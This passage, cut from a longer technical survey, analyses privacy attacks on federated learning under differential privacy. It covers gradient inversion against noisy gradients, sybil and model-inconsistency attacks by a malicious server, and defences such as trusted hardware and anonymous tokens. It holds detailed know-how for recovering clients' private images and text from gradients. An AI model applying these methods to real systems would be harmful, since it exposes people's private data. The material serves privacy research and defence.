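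Honest training rarely releases the same value twice. The server updates the model after each round, so even the same examples produce a different gradient. Clients also draw new batches, and the participating clients change. A server can remove this protection by repeating the same model and participants.

However, a single gradient can contain several noisy copies of the same input, because in a fully connected layer every neuron that only the target activates gives another copy. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues, 2025) cites a result for two-layer networks with Gaussian noise in the gradient. The lower limit on the reconstruction error grows with the noise and the size of the input, and shrinks in proportion to the number of hidden neurons.

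Clipping cancels this advantage for Gaussian noise. If a gradient of the same length spreads evenly over 100 times as many neurons, each copy is ten times weaker. Averaging 100 times as many copies also reduces the noise tenfold, so the attacker gains nothing. With uniform noise, taking the midpoint between the largest and smallest copies reduces the error about a hundredfold, so the attacker still gains a factor of ten.

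### Many answers with bounded error

Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* that answers to enough different questions reveal almost an entire database, even if every answer contains a small error. Suppose each of $n$ people has a secret bit, and an attacker may ask for the sum of any group's bits. Every answer is within $E$ of the true sum.

The attacker asks for the sum of the bits in every possible group of people, then searches for any list of bits that agrees with all the answers to within $E$. The true list does, so at least one such list exists. Consider the group of people whose true bit is 1 but whose bit in the attacker's list is 0. The true sum for this group is its size, and the attacker's sum is 0. Both are within $E$ of the same answer, so the group has at most $2E$ members. By the same argument, at most $2E$ people have a true bit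 of 0 but a 1 in the attacker's list, so the list is wrong for at most $4E$ people.

With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the attacker recovers at least 96% of the bits, but this version of the attack needs $2^n$ questions, which is impossible in practice. Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient attack that needs about $n \log^2 n$ random questions and recovers almost all the bits if the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. Noise with a fixed limit therefore cannot protect a growing database against a growing number of questions. Unbounded noise of a similar size has the same weakness, because the theorem depends on the size of the errors, not on whether they have a strict limit.

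Sums over different groups of clients resemble these questions, but honest federated learning does not meet the theorem's conditions because the clients' values change from round to round and the server does not choose the groups. Balle and colleagues note that database reconstruction depends on an attacker who controls the questions, whereas in machine learning the model's developer controls the computation. But in federated learning, the attacker may be the server, which sends out the model and selects the clients.

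### Privacy loss over many rounds

Even if no value repeats, each round gives the server more evidence about a client. For Gaussian noise, the values of $\rho$ add up, so $T$ rounds at the same noise level are equivalent to one round with noise $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller. Hayes and colleagues' attack exploits this by adding up each candidate's scores across rounds. The correct candidate's total grows in proportion to $T$, and the random variation only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

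The table continues the example with noise five times the clipping limit and a one-in-a-million baseline. It assumes that the server knows when the client took part.

| Rounds with this client | Total $\rho$ | Limit on success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0003% |
| 44 | 0.88 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 400 | 8 | 23% |
| 1,500 | 30 | 99.9% |

Noise that is ample for a single round can therefore fail over a training run, depending on how often a given client takes part. In Kairouz and colleagues' handwriting experiment, the average client took part in 44 rounds. In their smaller next-word experiment, which had far more users, the average user took part less than once. A consortium of ten hospitals that all join every round would be in the last row of the table after 1,500 rounds. To bring the limit on reconstruction back to 0.3%, it would need noise of about 19 times the clipping limit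 instead of five.

With bounded noise, each round also gives the attacker another chance to see a revealing extreme value. If a client raises one coordinate by one step in each of 1,500 rounds, the probability that discrete Laplace noise of scale 1 exposes the change at least once is about 3% when the noise is cut off at ±10, and below one in ten billion when it is cut off at ±30.

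## Inversion attacks tested against noisy gradients

The formal limits may be much stricter than necessary against current attacks. Several teams have added noise to gradients and measured what these attacks still recover. The attackers in their experiments only observe, as an honest-but-curious server would.

### Reading the similarity scores

Most of these experiments measure the peak signal-to-noise ratio. A score of $p$ decibels means a typical pixel error of $10^{-p/20}$ of the brightness range, or 1% at 40 decibels and 10% at 20.

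A useless guess still scores well above zero. A plain grey image scores 12 decibels against a photograph whose pixels typically differ from their average by a quarter of the brightness range. It scores about 11.5 on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, two collections of small colour photographs. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, an entirely black image scores about 9.5. An attack that reaches 12 decibels on colour photographs may therefore have recovered nothing.

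Another common measure, structural similarity, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images.

### Older attacks lose most of their accuracy

In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared eight attacks on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset, at 256 by 256 pixels. The attacked model was a small classifier with two convolutional layers, and each gradient came from a single image. They added Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 to every coordinate of the gradient, without clipping it or calculating $\varepsilon$. The table shows scores in decibels for five of the attacks.

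| Attack | No noise | Noise of variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient matching (2019) | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Gradient matching that favours smooth images (2020) | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Search within an image generator (2023) | 20.1 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuned diffusion model (2024) | 29.4 | 11.7 |
| Guided diffusion model (2025) | 41.1 | 15.0 |

All seven older attacks scored between 6.6 and 13.9 decibels with noise, close to or below what a grey image would score. Gradient matching searches for an image whose gradient matches the noisy one. No natural image produces such a noisy gradient, so the search fills the picture with speckle that reproduces part of the noise. Favouring smooth images in the search limits the speckle.

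Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Mjölnir*, found a similarly sharp drop on small images. On MNIST, the original gradient matching attack scored 17.1 decibels with noise labelled $\varepsilon = 10$, 8.0 decibels at $\varepsilon = 5$ and 0.2 decibels at $\varepsilon = 1$.

### Why a model of natural images helps

Noise spreads evenly over all of a gradient's coordinates, but natural images can produce only a small part of all possible gradients. An attacker who knows which part can remove most of the noise. Suppose a gradient of length 20 has 10,000 coordinates, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The noise vector has a length of about 100, five times that of the gradient. If the attacker knows that the gradient lies in a particular 100-dimensional subspace, projecting onto that subspace preserves the gradient and reduces the noise vector's length to about 10.

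A diffusion model supplies this kind of knowledge about images because it has learned to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Meng and colleagues use the stolen gradient to guide this process. At every step, the diffusion model predicts a clean image. The attacker calculates the gradient this image would produce in the attacked model, compares it with the stolen gradient and adjusts the image to reduce the difference.

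The result combines what the attacker observed with what images usually look like. For a single feature of the image, such as the width of a face, let $\mu$ be the average value across images, $\tau^2$ the variance across images, $y$ the noisy observation and $s^2$ the variance of the noise. If both distributions are Gaussian, the best estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\, y + \frac{s^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\, \mu .$$

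The observation gets 90% of the weight when the noise variance is a ninth of the variance across images, and the average image gets 90% when the noise variance is nine times the variance across images. As the noise grows, the reconstructed image can stay sharp and plausible while showing less and less of the target.

The next table gives the scores of the guided diffusion attack at different noise levels.

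| Noise variance | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.0 dB | 27.9 dB |
| 0.001 | 24.1 dB | 24.2 dB |
| 0.01 | 15.0 dB | 15.2 dB |
| 0.1 | 9.0 dB | 8.6 dB |

These scores overstate what an attacker would get. During a run, the reconstructed image first approaches the original, then moves away as it begins to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues report the score at the best step, which they could identify only because they had the original. An attacker who knows the noise level could stop once the remaining gradient mismatch is about as large as the expected length of the noise vector, but Meng and colleagues did not test such a rule.

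Gaussian and Laplace noise of the same variance gave almost the same scores, and Meng and colleagues conclude that the shape of the distribution hardly matters. But their attack could not have exploited the shape, because it measures the mismatch by Euclidean distance and does not check individual coordinates against a noise limit.

Mixing the gradients of several images protected against this attack even without noise. The attack's score fell from 41.1 decibels for one image to 24.5 for a batch of two, 17.5 for four and 12.1 for eight. Summing gradients over eight clients with one image each would therefore make the reconstructions little better than a grey image. The choice of model mattered as much. On ResNet-18, a standard deeper classifier, the attack scored only 10.8 decibels for a single portrait without noise.

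### Removing noise from the gradient itself

Liu and colleagues apply a diffusion model to the gradient instead of the image. The attacker builds a substitute network whose gradients have the same layout as the stolen gradient. The attacker then feeds clothing images from Fashion-MNIST to this network and trains the diffusion model on the resulting clean gradients, arranged as square grids.

A noisy gradient resembles an intermediate stage of the diffusion process. If the noise has standard deviation $M$, the attacker multiplies the stolen gradient by $1/\sqrt{1+M^2}$ and starts denoising at the step with the same ratio of signal to noise. The diffusion model removes the noise, and the attacker runs an ordinary inversion attack on the result. An attacker who doesn't know $M$ can guess the multiplier. Guessing lowered the scores only slightly in most tests.

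The table compares this attack with the original gradient matching attack and with GRNN, a 2022 attack that trains a small network to generate the image. The attacker saw one client's gradient. Scores are in decibels.

| Images | Stated $\varepsilon$ | Gradient matching | GRNN | Mjölnir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.2 | 14.7 | 17.9 |
| MNIST | 10 | 17.1 | 20.2 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.1 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
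| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 18.6 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| STL-10 | 1 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 17.3 | 21.0 | 19.8 |

Removing the noise helped greatly on handwritten digits. On colour photographs, Mjölnir did about as well as GRNN, and its score on STL-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$ was close to what a plain grey image would score. A version that also learned from noisy gradients did better, reaching 23.5 decibels on CIFAR-100 at $\varepsilon = 10$. Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of about 209% over older attacks, but percentage changes in decibels mean little because the scale is logarithmic and some of the older scores are close to zero. They also found that the attack works poorly on transformers, the type of network behind language models.

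Denoising cannot weaken a valid differential privacy guarantee, because it is post-processing. The values of $\varepsilon$ in this experiment are doubtful, though. Liu and colleagues set the noise by

$$\sigma = \frac{2C}{m} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ limits the length of a client's gradient and $m$ is the size of the smallest local dataset. Dividing by $m$ is correct if the client clips each example's gradient to length $C$ and then averages, because replacing one example moves the average by at most $2C/m$. If the client clips only the average, one example can move it by up to $2C$, and the noise is $m$ times too small. Liu and colleagues do not report $C$, $m$ or the batch size, so a reader cannot work out how much noise they added.

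Liu and colleagues' results suggest that they added little noise. At a stated $\varepsilon = 2$, the cosine similarity between the denoised and the original gradients was between 0.990 and 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. If $\varepsilon = 2$ had covered all of a client's data, the noise in each coordinate would have been 2.4 times the sensitivity. By the information limit of Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, the noisy gradient would then have revealed at most about 0.12 bits about the client on average, which is too little for any denoiser to rebuild an unfamiliar gradient. Either the noise was much weaker, or the gradients of different images are so alike that the diffusion model could predict most of the original gradient without seeing the noisy one. Comparing the gradients of unrelated images would show which explanation is right, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

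### Telling recovery from invention

A sharp, realistic face is weak evidence of a successful attack, because a diffusion model can generate one without any information from the gradient. A simple control is to run the same attack on pure noise, or on a gradient computed from a different person's image, and compare the result with the target. If the similarity score hardly changes, the original reconstruction came from what the diffusion model learned in training.

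An identification test gives a clearer result. The researcher mixes the target with 999 similar portraits and checks whether the reconstruction is closer to the target than to any of the others. A reconstruction that contains no information about the target passes about once in a thousand attempts. The researcher can also check the reconstruction for a detail that no model could predict, such as the digits on a number plate.

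Repeating the attack from different random starting points helps to locate the invented parts of a reconstruction, because details that change from run to run do not come from the gradient. This test works only alongside the control with pure noise, since invented details may also stay the same across runs if they are common to most images of that kind, such as the two eyes in a portrait.

A sharper reconstruction can be less accurate. When several faces are consistent with the gradient, their average is blurred but has the smallest expected squared error. A sharp face drawn at random from the same set has twice that error on average, which lowers the score by about three decibels.

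Meng and colleagues tested noisy gradients using a diffusion model trained on a different collection of faces, so its typical output already resembled the targets. Without noise, the same model reconstructed scenes and objects at about 26 and 27 decibels, which it could not have done by drawing typical faces. But they compared the noise levels only on portraits, and it remains unclear how much of the face in a 15-decibel reconstruction belongs to the target. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues report an identification test.

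### Noise on a clipped batch

Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, tested conditions closer to secure aggregation. They computed a gradient for each of 32 images, clipped each gradient to length 1, summed them and added Gaussian noise to the sum. The server would receive the same kind of noisy sum if 32 clients held one image each.

The attack extends the idea behind the cocktail party attack. A fully connected layer's weight gradients are mixtures of its inputs, so with 32 images they lie in a subspace of at most 32 dimensions. The attacker estimates this subspace for every fully connected layer, then runs gradient matching with a penalty for images that fall outside it. Dividing each weight gradient by its bias gradient narrows the subspace slightly, because the mixing factors then add up to 1, but this made little difference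 once there was noise.

On a three-layer fully connected network with CIFAR-10 images, at least some images stayed recognisable until the noise had as much energy as the gradient. On VGG-16, a convolutional network for larger photographs, they stayed recognisable until the noise had about 32 times the gradient's energy. The noise spreads over all of VGG-16's roughly 138 million weights, while the images' contribution to the gradient of each fully connected layer lies in only a few directions. Noise energy is therefore a poor guide to protection across models.

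These thresholds depend partly on the best reconstruction in each batch, which Bouros and Liavas chose by comparing the reconstructions with the originals. An attacker would not have the originals, though a person can often see which pictures have come out well.

They did not calculate $\varepsilon$, but it can be calculated from their settings. At the two thresholds, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0046 of the clipping limit for the smaller network and 0.0026 for VGG-16, which gives $\varepsilon$ of about 25,000 and 78,000 respectively for one step at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Even the strongest noise they tried, 0.008 of the limit, was less than an eighth of the weakest noise in Kairouz and colleagues' largest language-model run. In the smaller network, noise of half the clipping limit would have had about 12,000 times the gradient's energy, whereas the attack already failed on most images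 when the noise had about three times the gradient's energy.

Bouros and Liavas tested only images. They say that TIGER, a 2026 attack on text that combines subspaces from several transformer layers, is more robust to noise than earlier attacks of its kind.

### When noise is called differential privacy

Noise does not give differential privacy without clipping or another limit on sensitivity. *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes the full procedure, including clipping and a formula for the noise. Other papers use the term "differential privacy" for defences that omit part of this procedure.

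In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) compare against "DPSGD", which they define as the gradient plus random noise. Their theorems include a clipping limit, but Ren and Zhang report neither its value in the experiments nor an $\varepsilon$. They simulated three clients with batches of 16 images and attacked the gradients of a ResNet-18 modified to make it easier to attack. The table gives the structural similarity for CI-Net, which trains a large network to generate the images and was the strongest of their five attacks on undefended gradients.

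| Images | No noise | $\sigma = 0.001$ | $\sigma = 0.004$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

On CIFAR-10, the weaker noise did almost nothing to stop the attacks but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.1%. The stronger noise removed most of the similarity between the reconstructed and original images and lowered accuracy to 85.1%. Whether either level provides useful differential privacy depends on the missing clipping limit. If the limit was 1 and the noise was added to the average gradient over 16 images, the stronger noise gives $\varepsilon \approx 200$ for one step.

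Low similarity scores can also be misleading. On ImageNet, the original gradient matching attack scored 0.11 without noise and 0.17 with the weaker noise. The score rose even though the noise did not help the attacker, because scores this low do not measure how much of the image the attacker has recovered.

A third example is *SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), a proposal for safer federated training of language models. It reports a fall from 31.7 to 18.9 decibels at $\varepsilon = 1$. The privacy tests used network traffic records rather than photographs or text, and the inversion experiments ran only on synthetic data, according to the ethics statement.

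$\varepsilon$ is also uncertain. Mohammad and Bayazıt list a clipping limit of 0.1, $\sigma = 0.01$ and a batch size of 32, but give no privacy accounting. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of noise added to the average over a batch, one step has $\varepsilon \approx 1.5$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If clients add the same noise to a whole clipped update, $\varepsilon$ is about 98. If $\sigma$ is a multiple of the clipping limit, as is common, $\varepsilon$ is about 5,500. Removing the noise from their complete system also lowered the attacker's score from 15.1 to 14.2 decibels, whereas the score would have risen if the noise had been protective.

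The next table compares the noise in the five experiments. The last column gives $\varepsilon$ for a single step at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, calculated from the published settings.

| Experiment | Noise per coordinate | Clipping limit | Reported $\varepsilon$ | Calculated $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | 1, 5 and 10 | Unknown |
| Meng and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.32 | None | None | No finite value |
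| Bouros and Liavas | 0.0005 to 0.008 | 1 per image | None | 8,000 to 2.4 million |
| Ren and Zhang | 0.001 and 0.004 | Not reported | None | Unknown |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 to 5,500 |

These experiments show that noise can fail when its size is chosen arbitrarily, but none shows an attack succeeding against noise with a sound and small $\varepsilon$.

### Noise of a fixed length

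Ren and Zhang also propose a defence, NODE, which is the closest thing to bounded noise in these experiments. The client adds noise in a random direction perpendicular to its gradient $g$. The noise has a fixed length relative to $g$, so the result $g'$ always has the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ to $g$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient.

NODE with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduced structural similarity to 0.08 against CI-Net on CIFAR-10, with 89.3% accuracy. Gaussian noise in the same test gave higher similarity and lower accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.7$, NODE still left similarity at 0.96.

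Ren and Zhang claim that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as Gaussian noise, provided that no example's gradient is more than a fixed multiple of the average gradient. Their proof compares only the size of the noise. It overlooks that the length of the output reveals the length of the gradient:

$$\lVert g' \rVert = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\alpha} .$$

If the server receives a vector of length 50 and knows that $\alpha = 0.1$, it can work out that the true gradient has length 5. If one person's data would change that length to 5.01, the output would have length 50.1, and anyone who knows the two possible gradients could tell with certainty whether the person's data were present. The mechanism therefore cannot satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy for any $\varepsilon$ with $\delta$ below 1. The five attacks all predate NODE and do not use this leak, so their low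 similarity scores do not rule out a better attack. In a sum over several clients, the random directions of the other clients' noise would obscure the length, but Ren and Zhang do not analyse this case.

### The missing experiment

None of these teams tested discrete noise, independent bounded noise, or noise shares in a securely aggregated sum. Researchers could run such a test without the cryptography by calculating the sum modulo $m$ directly and giving it to the attacker.

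The test should start from a setting where the attack works without noise, because otherwise a failure could not be attributed to the noise. Sums over 32 to 128 clients with one image each would suit the subspace attack and the repeated subtraction of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi. Each client would clip and rotate its update, round it to integers, add its noise share and reduce the result modulo $m$. A run with rounding but no noise would separate the effect of rounding from that of the noise.

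The researchers would then compare continuous Gaussian noise with discrete Gaussian and Skellam shares, discrete Laplace noise with a distant cut-off, and flat bounded noise. At equal variance, any difference in the attacker's success would come from the shape of the distribution. A separate comparison at equal $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ would show which noise protects best for the same formal guarantee. The noise should range from 0.001 to 5 times the clipping limit, to cover both the levels in published attacks and those that give useful privacy. Some runs should leave out a fifth of the shares to simulate clients dropping out.

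The attacks would have to exploit each noise distribution. Against bounded noise, the attacker should discard every candidate that would require noise beyond the limit. If the defence uses a random rotation, the attacker should check candidates in the rotated coordinates, where the limit applies, because undoing the rotation makes even uniform noise nearly Gaussian. An attack based only on Euclidean distance would miss the weakness that the experiment is meant to find.

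Researchers should count an attack as successful when it picks the true image from a list of candidates, and compare its success rate with that of blind guessing. They should report results for the most exposed images as well as the average. They would also need many trials, because an attack that fails in all of 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 attempts with no successes.

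## When the server controls the other participants

Noise shares protect a client only if the other participants add theirs and keep them secret. In most systems the server decides who takes part, so a malicious server can arrange a round in which neither condition holds.

### Filling a round with sybils

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a server can single out one client. The server registers fake devices, called sybils, then selects the target for a round and fills every other place with sybils that submit zeros and add no noise. The sum is therefore the target's clipped update plus one noise share. If the sybils submit other values, the server subtracts these known values from the sum. The attack needs only a few such rounds, and the server can train honestly in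 the rest, so the finished model still works.

Secure aggregation and distributed noise both rely on enough participants being honest, which a client cannot check. Boenisch and colleagues say they are not claiming that the cryptographic primitives are broken. In their attack, secure aggregation still reveals only the sum, and the target still adds the prescribed noise.

With $n$ clients, one client's share of the noise has $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the total noise's standard deviation. For 1,000 clients that is about 3%, so the privacy parameter $c/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$ in Kairouz and colleagues' guarantee grows about 32-fold. The ordinary $\varepsilon$ can grow by an even larger factor. The table assumes total noise with a standard deviation of five times the clipping limit, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.98$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ in an honest round. The last column gives an upper bound on the server's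 chance of picking the target's data from a million equally likely candidates. In an honest round, that bound is 0.0003%.

| Clients in the round | One share, in clipping limits | $\varepsilon$ with one share | Limit on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 11.6 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 50 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 296 | almost 100% |

Large rounds normally make noise shares attractive, because each client can add less. Under this attack, they leave the target with the least protection.

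### What the server recovers

Boenisch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDB film reviews. Their main setting had 100 participants, a clipping limit of 1 and total noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the target's share was about 0.01. This noise would have been weak even in an honest round. For one round at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon$ is about 98 when all 100 participants add their noise and about 5,400 when only the target does.

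The server also altered the first layer so that each neuron was active on only a few examples, a method the team calls "trap weights". It then divided each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, as in the attacks without noise.

In a test with 50 participants and 20 images per client, the server could separate 87% of the target's images from the rest of the batch when all the other participants were sybils. (This figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 95%.) The share fell to 40% when ten clients, including the target, were honest, and to zero when 40 were. These figures count any image that is not mixed with others, however noisy, and the average signal-to-noise ratio was only 0.015 at best.

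The published pictures accordingly range from easily recognisable images to mixtures and almost pure noise. To improve them, the server discarded the noisiest reconstructions, grouped similar ones and averaged each group. Averaging helps because trap weights can expose the same image at many neurons, up to 70 out of 1,000 in one test. Boenisch and colleagues do not report an identification test, so the main evidence that a person could recognise the images is the examples they show.

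For text, the server recovered a noisy embedding of each word and looked up the closest word in the vocabulary. This lookup corrects small errors completely. The attack recovered text from the film reviews despite the noise, except when the model already classified a review well, which made the gradient tiny.

### Why some examples are less protected

Every coordinate receives noise of the same size, but the examples' gradients differ in size. Suppose one example alone activates neuron $j$, and $c_j$ is again the rate at which the error changes with the neuron's value. The server's estimate of pixel $k$ is

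$$\hat{x}_k = \frac{c_j x_k + z_k}{c_j + z_0},$$

where $z_k$ and $z_0$ are the noise in the weight and bias gradients. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and $c_j$ is well above $s$, the noise in the weight gradient causes a pixel error of about $s/|c_j|$. An example with a ten times larger $c_j$ comes out with a tenth of the error.

Clipping does not even this out, because it limits the length of a whole layer's gradient rather than each neuron's share of it. If most neurons have small gradients, one neuron can have a large gradient without triggering clipping. A server can exploit this by altering the next layer so that most of the model's error flows through a few neurons. When Boenisch and colleagues concentrated the error on 100 of 1,000 neurons, reconstructions from those neurons were clearer than when all neurons contributed equally.

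The clipping limit still restricts what the server can gain. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical CIFAR-10 image is a vector of length about 30, so $c_j$ cannot exceed about 0.03 if the gradient's length is at most 1. Even if one image at one neuron uses the entire limit, one noise share of 0.01 gives a typical pixel error of about 30% of the brightness range. A person may still recognise the image, because the errors are independent from pixel to pixel and the eye averages them out. If 20 images share the limit equally, the error for each is about 4.5 times as large.

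The pixel error in this calculation depends heavily on the original noise level. If the total noise were five times the clipping limit, one of 100 shares would be half the clipping limit, and the pixel error would be 15 times the brightness range. Direct division would then recover nothing useful, although the server might still identify the image from a short list of candidates.

### If the shares are bounded

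In an honest round, the limit on each participant's share of the noise reveals almost nothing. But once a server that controls the other participants has subtracted their shares, the only noise left is the target's own, which lies within a small range.

Suppose each of 1,000 clients adds noise of −1, 0 or 1 step to each coordinate with equal probability. In an honest round, the total noise in a coordinate has a standard deviation of about 26 steps. If the other 999 clients are sybils, the server learns every coordinate of the target's rounded update to within one step. For a change of one step in one coordinate, the lower limit on $\delta$ rises from about $10^{-477}$ in the honest round to 1/3 in the sybil round.

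The server can also rule out candidate updates, as it can with flat joint noise. If a wrong candidate differs from the true update by one step in 35 coordinates, the chance that the noise it implies is within the limit in every coordinate is less than one in a million. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, such a candidate would fit better than the true update about once in 7,000 comparisons.

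Unbounded shares can be just as revealing, because most Pólya shares are zero. If 1,000 of them add up to discrete Laplace noise with scale 100, the target adds no noise to about 99% of the coordinates.

The Poisson binomial mechanism's pure $\varepsilon$ for a change in one client's value is the same for any number of clients, so sybils cannot raise it. However, they do remove the much stronger Rényi guarantee.

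### How feasible the attack is

Boenisch and colleagues cite a research project in which Google placed 189 test devices in the live training of Gboard, its phone keyboard, alongside real users. The company that runs a system can therefore add participants it controls.

Filling a whole round with sybils is harder. The Gboard training runs described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 6,500 devices per round. If 189 of those withheld their noise shares, the privacy parameter would rise by only 1.5%. A full attack would need 6,499 sybils, which Boenisch and colleagues expect only well-funded attackers could afford. They also consider a few colluding employees a realistic threat, since two or three people can often approve a change to a company's code.

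### Sending clients different models

A malicious server can also isolate a client without sybils. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends the target an ordinary model and everyone else an altered one whose gradient is always zero. A ReLU neuron that is never active has a zero gradient, for example. The other clients follow the protocol and unknowingly submit zeros, so the sum is the target's gradient.

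This attack works for any number of clients, even if the secure aggregation is perfect. The security proof for secure aggregation assumes that an attacker cannot influence honest clients' inputs, but in federated learning those inputs depend on the model the server sends.

A less conspicuous version affects only a few weights, perhaps two out of millions. The server alters the target's model so that these weights have a non-zero gradient only if the target's batch has a chosen property, such as containing a particular record. It makes the other clients' gradients zero for those weights and leaves the rest of training nearly unchanged.

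Noise shares protect the target much better here than against sybils. Boenisch and colleagues point out that honest clients add their noise even when their gradients are zero. The server removes the mixing of updates, but the full noise remains. The server is then equivalent to the informed adversary, who knows every update except the target's, so the reconstruction limits for that adversary still apply. They hold for any model the server sends because clipping always limits the update.

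### Noise that does not depend on other clients

One remedy is the local model, in which each client adds the full noise itself. Boenisch and colleagues recommend that clients who do not trust the server either do this or not take part. Under the local model, Sybils give the server no advantage, but updates with many weights become almost useless for training. Suppose 10,000 clients each add noise with a standard deviation of five times the clipping limit to each of a million weights. The summed noise vector then has a length of about 500,000 times the clipping limit, while the sum of the updates has a length of at most 10,000 times the limit.

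A separate committee can instead draw joint noise and add it before the server sees the sum. The target's update then gets the full noise even if every other client is a sybil. At least one committee member must be outside the server's control, so this protection can fail if the server appoints the committee from its own list of clients. Drawing joint noise is also slow. Boenisch and colleagues knew of no practical protocol in 2023, and Capano and colleagues found none that draws joint noise for gradients among the 22 designs they surveyed. Newer protocols are faster, but still slow for updates with millions of coordinates.

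### Proof that participants are real

A server can register public keys for its sybils before training begins, so clients need evidence that each key belongs to a separate, genuine device.

*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023) proposes an architecture for this at Apple. One service checks that a device is genuine and limits how many tokens it receives. Another issues the tokens without learning the device's identity. Each contribution must carry a token, so an attacker with a few phones can make only a few contributions. Two servers then add up secret shares of the contributions, and privacy holds if at least one of them is honest.

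In this design, each device decides at random whether to take part and sends its contribution through an anonymising network. To isolate one person, a server would have to make that person's device take part, keep out all other honest clients and supply the rest of the batch itself. Hiding who took part also strengthens the formal guarantee against the server, which Talwar and colleagues say improves from $\varepsilon \approx 100$ to $\varepsilon \approx 1$ for typical settings.

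The servers can also reject a batch if contributions arrive at more than twice the expected rate. If honest clients contribute at their usual rate, they make up at least half of every accepted batch, so the privacy parameter worsens by a factor of only about $\sqrt{2}$.

A token proves that a device is genuine but doesn't show that its owner is independent of the server. A phone manufacturer has many genuine devices and may also run the service that checks them. Talwar and colleagues allow different parts of one company to run the two servers, though they consider separate organisations safer.

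### Checks on the model and the noise

To prevent the server from sending them different models, clients can compare what they received. For example, they could include a fingerprint of the model when they generate their pairwise masks, so that the masks cancel only between clients with the same model. A public log of models would serve the same purpose.

These checks do not stop sybils or a server that sends everyone the same harmful model. Boenisch and colleagues see no reliable way for a client to tell altered weights from honestly trained ones, because the client sees the model only occasionally and doesn't know the other clients' data. Publishing every model would also reveal the intermediate versions to outsiders, though hundreds or thousands of devices already receive them.

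Clients can also prove that they drew their noise correctly. Fu and Wang mention a scheme by Biswas and colleagues for binomial noise, which is discrete and bounded. The scheme relies on fair coin flips, so it does not apply directly to Laplace noise. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can confirm that a client calculated its gradient correctly.

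Such proofs expose a client that omits its noise, but they fail against sybils. A sybil can draw its noise correctly, prove that it did so, and tell the server the value. The server then subtracts that value, and the target is again left with only one share of noise. Verification therefore helps only if the noise is also secret from the party that controls the sybils.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer, designed so that the operator cannot read its memory. The processor can issue a signed fingerprint of the program running in this environment, which lets a client check the program before sending any data. If this program adds the noise, the other clients don't need to add any.

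The hardware's main weakness is side channels, such as patterns of timing or memory access that reveal what the program is processing. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to find new ones. The hardware guarantees only which program runs, so someone also has to check that the program protects privacy.

Daly and colleagues illustrate their programming interface with a short program that adds a random integer between −10 and 10 to a running total. If one person can change the total by 1, this noise has a $\delta$ of at least 1/21 for each release. The hardware would run such a program as securely as one with adequate noise.

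### What Google runs

Google's earlier system for training on phones computed gradients on the device. Daly and colleagues say it used secure aggregation and distributed noise to limit what the server could see. With considerable effort, users could inspect the software on their phones, but they had to trust the server's calculations and its choice of participants.

Google has since moved towards trusted hardware, which it first used for statistics. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Google Research, March 2025) describes this use in Gboard. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (December 2025) attributes the move to the "fragility and overhead" of cryptographic noise, and still calls model training a promising future use of the hardware.

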